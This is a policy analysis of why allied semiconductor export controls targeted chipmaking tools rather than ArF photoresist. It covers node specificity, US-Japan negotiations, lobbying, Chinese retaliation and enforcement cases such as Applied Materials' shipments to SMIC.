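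The result depends heavily on how good the Chinese resist is. If the fab could instead buy all the resist it needed from month 13, with no loss of yield, and went back to adding machines, it would be processing 52,000 wafers a month by month 24, compared with 40,000 under the tool ban. Its total for the two years would still be lower. A resist cutoff leaves the machines in place, so one good substitute is enough to restart the whole fab, but to get around a tool ban, China needs substitutes for many different machines.

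The example may understate the harm to the fab cut off from tools, because it assumes that the old machines keep working. That seems reasonable for two years if service continues. Graphien, a chip engineer writing under a pseudonym, reports in the article *Litho World & Commerce* that ASML's immersion machines are available more than 97% of the time and can run for months without intervention. But ASML sends engineers within hours when a machine fails badly, and a fab without that help would probably lose output sooner.

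A lack of foreign technology can do a lot of damage over a longer period. Khan cites a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in chips and would have fallen another decade behind without Western chip technology. So a planner who cared most about China's position in ten years had good reason to start with tools, even though a resist cutoff would have had a larger effect in the first year.

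### Ordinary and foreign-owned fabs

Suppose also that 30,000 of the example fab's 40,000 wafers a month are for 28 nm chips and 10,000 are for 7 nm chips, and that both lines use ArF immersion resist. A tool ban leaves both lines running. If governments cut off the whole grade of resist, both lines stop, and the fab loses three wafers of ordinary chips for every wafer of advanced ones.

American officials wanted to avoid that kind of damage. In August 2022, The Diplomat's *Lithography* reported that Washington was considering a ban on tools for individual Chinese fabs making chips at 14 nm or below. The ban was meant to limit advanced production without slowing the supply of older chips, which carmakers and electronics companies need.

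Foreign companies would have suffered too. They owned more than 40% of China's chipmaking capacity when Khan wrote the brief, including a 16 nm plant of Taiwan's TSMC and an 18 nm memory plant of South Korea's SK Hynix. Khan suggested exempting fabs owned by American and allied companies if they followed the allies' rules on selling chips. An exemption for photoresist would work only if the resist stayed in the fabs allowed to buy it.

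Photoresist was therefore the stronger lever for stopping Chinese chipmaking quickly, but withholding the whole ArF immersion grade was too drastic if the aim was to stop only advanced chips. A licence requirement limited to advanced fabs would have avoided most of the harm. The United States adopted one for its own materials, but Japan, the main supplier of photoresist, has no such rule. Even the American rule affects some older chips, because officials treat each building as a separate fab and, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* explains, a building with both advanced and older lines falls under the controls.

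### Whether a photoresist belongs to a node

Khan thought it would be easy to decide which materials to control, because photomasks and photoresists are specific to a node. This is plainly true of photomasks, since each one carries the pattern for a single chip design, which belongs to one node. But a photoresist is specific to a type of lithography, such as EUV or ArF immersion, and Khan acknowledged that each type serves a range of nodes.

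Whether a resist control would affect the right fabs therefore depends on where governments set the limit. Khan compared four possible limits, using forecasts of how much Chinese fabs would spend on tools at the nodes each would cover. The last column applies the brief's account of lithography to photoresist.

| Limit | Expected Chinese spending on tools, 2021 | Matching grade of photoresist |
|---|---|---|
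| 45 nm and below | $9.6 billion | ArF immersion, fairly closely |
| 28 nm and below | $7.5 billion | ArF immersion, though 40 nm lines use it too |
| 16 nm and below | $1.1 billion | None, since 28 nm and 40 nm lines also use ArF immersion |
| 5 nm and below | None | EUV, though some fabs also use it at 7 nm |

Khan considered 28 nm and 16 nm the most sustainable limits. A control on ArF immersion resist would have suited the 28 nm limit reasonably well, but the United States chose 16 nm for logic chips, and at that limit Khan's argument no longer works. Chipmakers have used immersion lithography on both sides of it. SMIC was already using the technique for 40 nm chips when Khan wrote the brief, and The Diplomat describes it as critical for the 28 nm lines on which Chinese chipmakers mainly depended. Khan also notes that TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion machines.

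The way fabs make 7 nm chips suggests that it would be hard to write separate controls for 28 nm and 7 nm resist. According to Graphien, multi-patterning on an immersion machine took three or four exposures for a few critical layers. The resist only has to work for one exposure at a time, so a resist good enough for the densest layers of a 28 nm chip may not differ much from one for a 7 nm chip.

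Resist makers adjust their products to each customer, so a supplier may well know that a particular formula is for a 7 nm process. But officials could not put that formula on a control list without a measurable property that distinguishes it from the others. None of the pre-October 2022 policy analyses described here proposed one.

Lithography machines raise a similar problem, but officials can set a limit on their overlay, or alignment error. The Dutch rules of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, and in October 2023 the United States extended its controls to machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm. Graphien doubted that these limits were strict enough, because a fab can improve the overlay of an older machine by running it more slowly, measuring more often and sending each wafer back to the same machine. Graphien concluded that the Dutch limit had not prevented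 production at 7 nm and that the newer American one probably would not prevent it at 14 nm.

Governments were thus willing to restrict machines that serve both 28 nm and 7 nm lines, even with an imperfect limit, so the overlap between nodes was probably not the only reason they did not restrict ArF resist. But the overlap does less harm with machines, because a fab that makes only 28 nm chips can keep using its old machines if officials refuse it a new one, while it has to stop production if they refuse it photoresist.

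### What officials said about the 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set out the October rules, argues that advanced chips help China to design nuclear weapons and missiles, improve military decisions and monitor its citizens. It adds that an ability to make such chips in China would be contrary to American interests. The bureau's press release for the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), quotes Under Secretary Alan Estevez as saying that the bureau wanted to keep sensitive technologies away from China's military, intelligence and security services. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) traces the approach to a speech by national security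 adviser Jake Sullivan on 16 September 2022.

Neither the press release nor the bureau's introduction to the rules mentions photoresists, gases or process chemicals, or explains why the rules list tools but not materials. CSIS points out that the published reasons mainly serve to show the government's legal authority to act, so they may reveal little about how officials chose between controls.

The bureau's workload forecasts offer a small clue. It expected 50 more licence applications a year for the newly listed tools, but only 25 for the end-use controls on chipmaking and toolmaking, which cover every American material that goes to an advanced Chinese fab. Twenty-five is low for products that fabs reorder all the time, even though one licence can cover several shipments. Officials may have assumed that suppliers would not bother to apply under a presumption of denial, or they may have given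 little thought to materials.

BIS addressed materials a year later, when it replied to public comments. Some commenters complained that the rules would shut American producers of basic materials out of the Chinese market. BIS answered that unlisted items generally need no licence if they are used only to make older chips. It added that its controls on Chinese toolmaking do not cover materials that finished machines use up. It described its method as a "scalpel approach".

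Suppliers can learn from these replies what they may sell, but not why BIS left photoresist off the list. A better clue is another October 2023 decision, in which BIS removed one type of deposition tool from its controls after a commenter pointed out that fabs had used it for more than a decade to make 65 nm chips. Controls on ArF immersion resist would have been hard to justify by the same standard, although BIS did not apply that standard to every tool.

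### Why the United States could start with tools

Tools had another advantage in October 2022, when the United States acted without waiting for its allies. CSIS considers American tools central to the policy because nearly every Chinese fab relied on them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* likewise links the early American focus on deposition tools to the large American share of that market.

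CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. This gave the United States some time to persuade the two governments to join the controls. The United States had no comparable position in photoresist. If it had acted alone, Chinese fabs could have bought from the Japanese companies that already led the market, and American suppliers would have lost sales with very little effect.

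The United States also hurried because, according to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers were already stocking up on tools. Stockpiled resist would run out long before a machine wore out, so even a government that planned to restrict both had reason to start with tools. But this can explain only a delay in restricting resist, and by the end of 2023 the United States had obtained Japanese and Dutch controls on tools but still none on ArF resist.

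## The record of negotiation, lobbying and retaliation

News reports and official statements give no sign that Washington specifically asked Japan to control photoresist during the 2022 and 2023 talks. The first reported request came in early 2024, and Tokyo put it off. Nobody appears to have documented Japanese chemical companies lobbying to keep materials off the control list. There is better evidence that Japanese officials feared Chinese retaliation, but they also feared it over tools, which Japan restricted anyway.

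### The talks of 2022 and 2023

The United States consulted its allies before October 2022 but issued its rules alone. According to CSIS, American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs the United States was unwilling to bear itself.

U.S. officials approached Japan that autumn. Ssessments' *U.S. pushes Japan and other allies to join China chip curbs*, a repost of a Nikkei report, quotes a Japanese government insider as saying that Tokyo had begun internal discussions at Washington's request. Japanese officials were working out which restrictions the country could adopt and planned to watch what the European Union and South Korea did. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then minister of economy, trade and industry, told reporters that the ministry was "holding hearings with domestic companies".

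On 9 December 2022, Nishimura spoke by telephone with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. METI's official summary, *Minister Nishimura Holds a Teleconference with H.E. Ms. Gina M. Raimondo* (2022), mentions export controls in four words, after a regional trade initiative, cooperation on semiconductors and American tax credits for electric cars. Choi's *US Requests Japan to Join Semiconductor Export Restrictions Against China* cites a report in the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* that Raimondo used the call to ask Japan to align with the American restrictions, the first such request from one cabinet member to another. Within days, the US government confirmed that it was talking to Japan and the Netherlands. The talks concerned chipmaking equipment, according to *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022), a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News.

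The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal in late January 2023 and kept its terms secret. CSIS attributes the secrecy to a hope that China would be less likely to retaliate. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American tools it could no longer buy. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* cites one person who said the deal covered some deep ultraviolet machines, a category that includes ArF immersion machines.

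CSIS thought the deal probably covered some other technologies in which the two countries are strong, and it mentioned Japan's ultra-pure chemicals in the same passage. This was an educated guess that none of its sources confirmed. Pan wrote at the time, in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, that nobody outside the talks knew whether Japan would restrict high-end photoresists. Japan published its list of 23 items on 31 March, and the list included no photoresists.

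Photoresist may still have come up indirectly. CSIS considered it safe to assume that Washington had asked for rules with the same goals as its own. If American officials asked Japan to copy their end-use rule, the request would have covered photoresist for advanced fabs without naming it. Japan did not adopt such a rule. Kevin Wolf, a Washington trade lawyer, noted in Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* (July 2023) that American rules still restricted items and services that the Japanese and Dutch rules did not.

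The claim that chemical companies or their governments blocked controls on materials is hard to sustain, because nobody had proposed such controls. Resistance in Japan may explain why the country declined an end-use rule, or why it did nothing about photoresist after 2024, but not why the United States left photoresist off its own list in October 2022.

### What the ministry heard from companies

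Reuters contacted ten Japanese chip-related companies on 30 January 2023, a few days after the deal. According to Euronews' *Japan's chip equipment makers in the dark about new China export restrictions* (2023), five said they were unaware of any contact from the ministry about the new restrictions. Two of the five, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Resonac, supply chip materials. The other five, including Tokyo Electron, did not respond to questions about the impact or possible Chinese retaliation.

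These answers fit poorly with the idea that materials suppliers had just negotiated an exemption, but they do not rule it out. A company's press office may not know about confidential talks, and the ministry held its hearings in the autumn, before there was a deal to discuss.

Nishimura disclosed little about the hearings. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) for 31 January shows that he twice declined to discuss the deal, including when a reporter asked how it might affect Japanese companies. Two weeks later, another reporter pointed out that China had accounted for 33% of Japanese toolmakers' sales in fiscal 2021. Nishimura replied that the ministry had asked companies about the effects of the American rules and had received no reports of a significant direct impact, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) for 14 February.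 He added that Japan had not decided on any new restrictions of its own.

The minister confirmed on the record that the ministry had consulted companies. The public statements do not name the companies and concern the American rules, which did little to restrict Japanese photoresist. A photoresist maker could truthfully have reported no direct impact from those rules and still have opposed a Japanese export control.

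### The photoresist request of 2024

In August 2023, Huawei released a smartphone with a Chinese-made chip more than a generation ahead of where American officials had hoped to stop China. This gave them a new reason to look for gaps in the export controls. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States was pressing Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea for tighter controls. Air Freight News' *US urges allies to squeeze China further on chip technology* contains the full report.

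Washington reportedly had a different request for each country. It wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. It wanted Germany to persuade Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, to ship fewer components to China. It was discussing export controls with South Korea because South Korea supplies spare parts for chipmaking tools. It wanted Japanese companies to limit their exports of specialised chipmaking chemicals to China, including photoresist. Bloomberg named JSR and Shin-Etsu as leading suppliers.

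American officials had raised the issue at a meeting on export controls in Tokyo in February. The Japanese and Dutch governments were unenthusiastic and wanted to assess the effect of their existing controls before considering new ones.

That answer was a postponement, and it covered the whole American package, not just chemicals. The two governments' later actions are more informative. Both tightened their controls on tools from September 2024 onwards, but neither added ArF or KrF resist, so any further American pressure for photoresist controls did not succeed.

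It is unclear how long Washington kept pressing on chip chemicals. In April, Fortune (2024) still listed them among the American requests and reported that officials hoped for an agreement with South Korea before the G7 summit in June. Bloomberg's September account of the talks with Japan covered the sale and servicing of tools, a type of memory chip and controls on particular Chinese companies, but did not mention chemicals. Japan may have refused, the United States may have dropped the request to make progress on tools, or the reporters may have left it out.

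The request was also harder to justify than the earlier request on tools. In 2022, American toolmakers had given up sales before Washington asked Japanese and Dutch companies to do the same. American companies sell much less photoresist than Japanese ones, so Japan would have borne most of the cost of a cutoff. This argument is inferred from market shares, and none of the reported Japanese replies make it.

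Germany was considering controls on materials before the reported American request to Japan. Bloomberg reported in 2023, in an article carried by SupplyChainBrain, that the German government had discussed limiting exports of chip chemicals to China, which would have affected Merck KGaA and BASF. Nearly a year later, Chancellor Olaf Scholz had still not taken a position.

### How far to trust the anonymous reports

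The reports of the 2024 request rely on unnamed sources. The American and Japanese ministries and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Many outlets published the Bloomberg report, but their versions all seem to go back to the same few people, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. The South China Morning Post's *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs* is the same report with small changes. According to Asia Times, the Chinese website Guancha also ran the story, under a headline saying that some of the allies had ignored the Americans.

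Nikkei Asia's *U.S. urges Japan and Netherlands to tighten China chip tech curbs* (2024) also reported that Washington wanted to cover chipmaking chemicals. It added that the Americans wanted controls on equipment for older chips, which Bloomberg had not reported, and this suggests that Nikkei did separate reporting. Reuters had its own source too, but Marianas Variety's *US urges allies to tighten China’s access to chip technology, Bloomberg reports* shows that this person confirmed only the request about ASML's servicing, and that Reuters cited Bloomberg for photoresist.

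Reports from two news organisations make it likely that American officials raised chipmaking chemicals with Japan, but the details are less certain. Bloomberg attributes its account of the Japanese and Dutch reply to "some of the people" and its account of the February meeting in Tokyo to a single person. None of the reports specify which grades of photoresist Washington had in mind, or whether it wanted a ban for all of China or only for advanced fabs. This omission matters because a ban on the whole ArF grade would also stop fabs that make ordinary chips.

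Anonymous sources are least reliable on motives. A Japanese official's request for time to assess the existing controls could be a polite refusal or a sincere plan to assess them. An American official might also talk to reporters to put public pressure on Tokyo, and a Japanese official might do so to reassure Beijing. The reports are good evidence that Tokyo did not agree at once, but they cannot show whether it was concerned about its chemical companies, China's reaction or something else.

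### Evidence of lobbying

Some lobbying over the chip controls is well documented, but it mostly concerns tools. WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* reports testimony that the trade lawyer Clete Willems gave to a US House committee in February 2023. He said that American companies had reported substantial harm from the October rules, while Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested that the rules would help their business in China.

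American toolmakers wanted Washington to remove the advantage that allied competitors had in China. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, reported that the toolmakers had proposed warning allies that allied companies could face additional American licence requirements if they kept serving Chinese customers that American companies could not. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2024 to complain about controls that only the United States applied. They were prepared to support tariffs on competing tools from allied countries.

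This lobbying may help explain why Washington put so much effort into restricting Japanese and Dutch tools. American companies have a much smaller share of the photoresist market than of the tool market, so Washington probably heard fewer complaints from them about losing business to Japanese resist makers.

Lobbying over materials is harder to find. American commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its rules would hurt producers of basic materials, and the bureau replied without changing its general approach. In Japan, the closest documented example is CISTEC's 2023 comment in favour of a short list of items, which suited chemical suppliers among others. But CISTEC did not ask the ministry to leave out photoresist, which was not in the draft.

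The Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Japan and its businesses should respond to U.S. economic security policies* points out that the choice of items to control directly affects each company's business and can shift market shares between companies. A Japanese resist maker that wanted to protect its sales could have made its case privately, at the ministry's hearings or elsewhere, and left no public record. It is reasonable to suspect that this happened, but the only evidence is that the companies had a motive and an opportunity.

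### What the chemical companies could have lost

Shin-Etsu Chemical's exposure to China is difficult to measure from its published figures. Its *Annual Report 2023* lists electronics materials at 31% of sales, or ¥875.6 billion, in the year to March 2023, but this business includes silicon wafers and rare earth magnets as well as photoresist. The report's overview splits sales between Japan, the United States, Europe, and "Asia and Oceania", which combines China with Taiwan and South Korea, where many of the world's largest fabs are.

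Worldwide sales of semiconductor photoresist came to $3.08 billion in 2025. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that China bought a third of it, matching its share of Japanese tool sales in fiscal 2021, and bought all of it from Japan. Japanese companies would then have earned about $1 billion from those sales. Japanese toolmakers would have earned as much from 2% of the $49.3 billion that China spent on tools that year.

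If Japan had only wanted to protect its exports, it would have had more reason to spare tools than photoresist. But the calculation leaves out wafers and other materials, and $1 billion is a lot of money to a handful of resist makers. They might also lose Chinese customers permanently if those fabs had to qualify another supplier's resist.

### JSR and its state owner

In June 2023, Japan Investment Corporation, a government fund overseen by the trade ministry, agreed to buy JSR, one of the largest photoresist makers, for ¥903.9 billion (about $6.3 billion). Once the deal closed, the ministry, which is also responsible for export controls, would oversee the owner of a company that those controls might affect.

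The people involved gave other reasons for the purchase. Eric Johnson, JSR's chief executive, cited intense pressure to invest and mergers among the company's customers and competitors (Kohli, 2023). The *Financial Times*, as summarised by Evertiq, reported that JSR had rejected an offer from the life sciences group Merck in autumn 2022 and then received two more from private equity firms. JSR's board approached the fund to keep the company Japanese-owned. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told Bloomberg that state ownership would protect JSR from a foreign takeover and make it a "national policy company".

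State ownership of a resist maker could discourage a government from restricting exports, because it would lose money, or make restrictions easier to impose, because there would be no private owner to object. None of the accounts of the purchase link it to a decision to leave photoresist uncontrolled.

JIC's purchase of JSR gave China some influence for a time because it needed approval from the Chinese antitrust regulator. JIC had planned to launch its offer to shareholders in late December 2023 but postponed it until late February at the earliest. Its chief executive, Keisuke Yokoo, said there was no specific problem with the regulator, and PYMNTS's *Japan Investment Corp Confident in $6.4 Billion JSR Corp Buyout* attributes the delay to procedure. On 14 March 2024, Caixin Global (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that JIC had received assurances of Chinese approval and would launch the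 offer as early as 19 March.

American officials raised photoresist in Tokyo while a fund under the same ministry was waiting for Beijing to approve its purchase of a photoresist company. Japanese officials must have known that a new control could put the purchase at risk. But no source reports that this risk influenced their reply, and they gave the same reply about tools. The purchase later went through, which would have removed that concern, yet Japan still did not restrict photoresist.

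JSR may soon change hands again. *Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR* (2026) reported an agreement on 9 November 2026.

### Toolmakers had more to lose

Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment on its control list, so commercial exposure to China was not enough to keep a product off it. China is the largest market for most Japanese toolmakers, according to *Export curbs to damage Japan's chip sector*, an article by Ma, Wang and colleagues in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Tokyo Electron also had good access to the government, and Leonard and colleagues describe its concerns as a major consideration for Japanese officials.

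The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the controls seem to have hurt Japanese toolmakers little. When the ministry announced them, Nishimura expected a "limited" effect on companies and promised to keep approving exports that had no military use, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. The toolmakers Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric told Reuters in July 2023 that they also expected little impact. Tokyo Electron's sales in China then rose sharply, partly because Chinese fabs were stocking up on less advanced machines.

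Toolmakers may thus have failed to prevent controls but won substantial concessions in how the ministry wrote and applied them. The ministry could restrict the most advanced machines and leave the rest of the trade alone. This would be harder with ArF resist, because officials have no published measure that separates resist for 7 nm chips from resist for 28 nm chips. A resist maker could reasonably fear losing its whole ArF business in China, while a toolmaker could expect to keep selling most of its machines there. Resist makers therefore had a stronger reason to object than their total sales suggest, though nobody has shown that they objected.

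### Threats of retaliation up to 2024

Japanese officials spoke more openly about China's reaction than about chemical companies, though usually anonymously. When Japan announced its controls on tools in March 2023, Beijing immediately warned against using trade as a weapon, according to SpaceDaily's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (2023). China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, later urged Japan to reverse the controls.

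Several Japanese officials told Reuters in July 2023 that they were uneasy about the American approach. One from the industry ministry saw no need to name a country when controlling the item was enough. Another said that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible. A third worried that China might respond by banning Japanese electric cars.

These fears help explain why Japan's controls do not name China, which Nishimura described as only one of 160 countries and regions affected. Japan could not have restricted photoresist as discreetly. If officials had refused licences for China, Chinese fabs would have noticed within months, as their stocks ran down.

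China's threats became more specific in 2024. Leonard and colleagues reported in September that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that China might cut off critical minerals that carmakers need. Toyota had invested in TSMC's new chip plant in Kumamoto and was deeply involved in Japan's chip policy, so officials took its concern seriously.

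After a maritime clash with Japan in 2010, China stopped selling rare earths to Japanese buyers for a time. In 2023, it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. American officials were working with Japan on ways to secure Japan's mineral supply, and they expected to reach an agreement on chip controls by the end of 2024.

Toyota's warning is the clearest reported case of a Japanese company pressing its government for caution over the chip controls. The carmaker depended on Chinese minerals, and its warning concerned controls on tools. Chemical companies may have had similar worries. Shin-Etsu makes both rare earth magnets and photoresist, so it could lose Chinese supplies for its magnets because of a control on photoresist.

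Retaliation, like lobbying, does not by itself explain why Japan treated tools and materials differently. China objected to the controls on tools, and Japan introduced them anyway. Retaliation explains the difference only if Japanese officials expected a harsher response to a control on photoresist. That is plausible, since a photoresist cutoff could stop fabs that were already running. But the threats reported in 2024 were about equipment, and no published statement by a Japanese official compares the responses expected to the two kinds of control.

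### China's measures against Japan in 2026

In January 2026, China moved from threats against Japan to broad trade measures, but the dispute was over Taiwan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the Japanese parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law allows the country to use its armed forces. China demanded that she retract the statement, then took a series of steps against Japanese trade.

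| Date in 2026 | Chinese measure | China's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Ban on exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military | National security, with reference to Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan |
| February | 20 Japanese companies put on a control list and 20 on a watch list | Part of the same dispute |
| 29 June | Another 20 organisations put on the control list and 20 on the watch list | Japan's "remilitarization" |
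| 8 September | Deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane | Dumping that harmed Chinese producers |

The scale of the January ban depends on how strictly China applies it. BOFIT's *With latest round of export bans, China-Japan economic relations deteriorate further* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites an estimate that more than 40% of Japan's goods imports from China in 2024 met the definition of dual-use products. But Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* explains that the ban applies only to military buyers, military uses and anything else that would improve Japan's military capabilities. That share is therefore the most the ban could affect. The last category is vague enough for China to stop sales to ordinary companies, including chip and chemical companies, if it believes the goods might end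 up in military use.

Exporters in China and elsewhere may not sell Chinese dual-use goods to organisations on the control list. To sell to those on the watch list, Chinese exporters need special licences, a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not serve a military purpose. According to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026), the June additions included several divisions of Mitsubishi Corporation on the control list and divisions of Fujitsu and Komatsu on the watch list.

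The September measure, on dichlorosilane, was the only one of the four aimed at a chipmaking material. Fabs use the gas to make thin films that contain silicon. While the anti-dumping investigation continues, importers may have to pay Chinese customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of the value of the dichlorosilane they bring in from Japan. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) names Shin-Etsu among the exporters affected. The Japanese government protested and promised to respond appropriately.

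China was restricting its own purchases of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking material. This was probably a manageable risk because many companies compete in the wider market, although Japan leads in the ultrapure grade that fabs need. Restricting purchases of ArF immersion resist would be much riskier, because China has bought it almost entirely from Japan.

These measures show that the fears of Japanese officials were realistic. China was willing to restrict trade with Japan across many industries over a political dispute, and a photoresist cutoff would give it another reason to do so. The measures could not have been retaliation for a control on photoresist, because Japan had not introduced one, and they came too late to explain the decisions of 2022 to 2024.

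China can still do Japan more harm, though its threats should arguably carry less weight in Tokyo now that Japan is suffering some of what was threatened. On the day of the January ban, *China Daily* reported that Beijing was considering further restrictions on rare earths, and by some estimates Japan still depends on China for about 60% of its supply.

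## Enforcement evidence: whether chemicals can be tracked and stopped

The allies could probably keep most advanced photoresist out of China as a whole, but they would struggle to keep it from one Chinese fab while supplying another nearby. Ordinary acids and gases would be harder to stop. Machines are easier to count than any chemical, but the three governments control them even though SMIC has obtained American machines without the required licences. Enforcement problems are therefore a good reason not to control most chemicals, but they only partly justify not controlling ArF resist.

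### Counting machines and counting bottles

SMIC bought 180 tools from the American toolmaker Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. That is three machines a month, averaging nearly $8 million each. Such machines have serial numbers, and the maker's engineers usually install them, so an investigator can try to trace a particular one.

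Lithography machines are even easier to track. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) put China's purchases of ASML's immersion machines at 90 in 2024 and argued that China probably could not keep its machines running without ASML's help. Each service visit lets the maker check on its machine again. American rules have ended some of these visits, because US companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites in late 2025.

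Chemicals are harder to track than chipmaking tools. They arrive in bottles, drums and cylinders, often through distributors, and a customs officer cannot identify a clear liquid without a laboratory test. The quantities can also be small. Suppose the fab in the earlier example, which processes 30,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and 10,000 at 7 nm, uses 2 ml of ArF immersion resist per coat, with 15 coats on each 28 nm wafer and 40 on each 7 nm wafer. The 28 nm line would then use 900 litres a month, and the 7 nm line would use 800 litres, or about 210 one-gallon bottles.

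If governments cut off only the 7 nm line, the fab could order 1,700 litres of resist for its 28 nm line instead of 900. A supplier that knows how many wafers the line processes should notice. But if ten 28 nm lines of the same size shared the extra order, each would order only 9% more, and a supplier could easily mistake that for a busy month.

A ban on the whole grade for all of China would avoid this problem, because it would not matter which fab received the bottles. McGuire makes the same argument about tools, saying that country-wide controls are relatively easy to apply and leave far fewer openings for diversion inside China than controls on named companies. BIS cannot rely on inspections to catch such diversion. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China.

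### Why photoresist is easier to trace than acid

Makers of advanced photoresist tailor it to each customer, so they usually know which fab will use a given formula. A government that wanted to check where the photoresist goes would have only a handful of companies to question.

Photoresist also spoils. High-end grades last only three to six months, which makes stockpiling nearly impossible, according to the *Commercial Times*, cited in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). That may be somewhat overstated, since MicroChemicals' *Critical shelf lifes Merck* lists six to nine months for several Merck resists, although these are less advanced grades. MicroChemicals, a German supplier, guarantees only three months of remaining life on delivery, so the newspaper's figure may describe the time left when a bottle reaches the fab.

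MicroChemicals' *Photoresists storage ageing refilling dilution* explains that cool storage slows the ageing of photoresist and that undemanding processes can sometimes use it long after its expiry date. Very demanding processes may need a different exposure dose or development time even before that date. A 7 nm line is among the most demanding, so old resist would be least useful to the fabs that a control would target.

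Spoilage also makes photoresist harder to smuggle. A detour through two other countries uses up part of its shelf life, and the bottles have to stay within a set temperature range throughout. A fab that depended on smuggled resist would need a new delivery every few months, and each delivery would give the authorities another chance to detect the smuggling.

### Linked fabs and straw buyers

Tools are a less reliable target than their size suggests. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. One fab made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other officially made older chips and could import many tools that work for both kinds of chip.

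The restricted fab could send a wafer across the bridge to be processed by a machine in the other building, then bring it back. An inspector would still find the machine at its documented location because it would never have moved. The restricted fab could get around a control on resist the same way, by having the unrestricted fab coat and expose its wafers. Patel and colleagues infer from the layout that the fabs share equipment, but they do not document a case of it.

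They found similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up, was building a fab across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips with ties to Huawei. They also warn that a buyer can take delivery of a tool at a warehouse and later move it to any fab. Rules based on ownership would not catch all such arrangements, because Chinese companies can cooperate without formal corporate links, as the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* points out.

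The evidence of straw buyers is firmer. In September 2025, BIS added two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, to the Entity List, saying they had illegally acquired American tools for SMIC and a SMIC affiliate in Beijing (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS adds 32 to Entity List for diverting items to China*, 2025).

### The Applied Materials case

The best documented case, between Applied Materials and SMIC, involved no straw buyer. In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell SMIC certain tools, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its conductivity. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials applied for licences and, while waiting, moved the last stage of production to its South Korean subsidiary.

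Applied Materials' plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, built part of each implanter and sent it to South Korea with nearly all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested the machines, and the company's subsidiary there shipped them to SMIC. Applied Materials' trade staff believed that this work "substantially transformed" the machines and put them outside American jurisdiction, but that test comes from customs law, not American export rules.

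BIS counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempted ones between November 2020 and July 2022, together worth about $126 million. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed in 2026 to pay $252.5 million. BIS said the penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and that the employees responsible no longer work for the company. Applied Materials must also complete two audits of its sales to China. If it fails to pay or to finish the audits, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years. Freifeld and Ward report that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their related investigations.

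The failure in this case was legal. Applied Materials misread the rules at a time when it feared losing SMIC's business to foreign competitors, but nobody lost track of a machine. SMIC placed the orders, the company knew where every implanter was going, and investigators could later list each shipment.

The case is still relevant to chemicals because it tested an end-user control. Before September 2020, most of the tools Applied Materials sold to SMIC did not need a licence. The implanters needed one afterwards only because SMIC was the buyer, and a control on resist for advanced fabs would work the same way. It would depend on suppliers reading the rules correctly while their customers pressed them to deliver.

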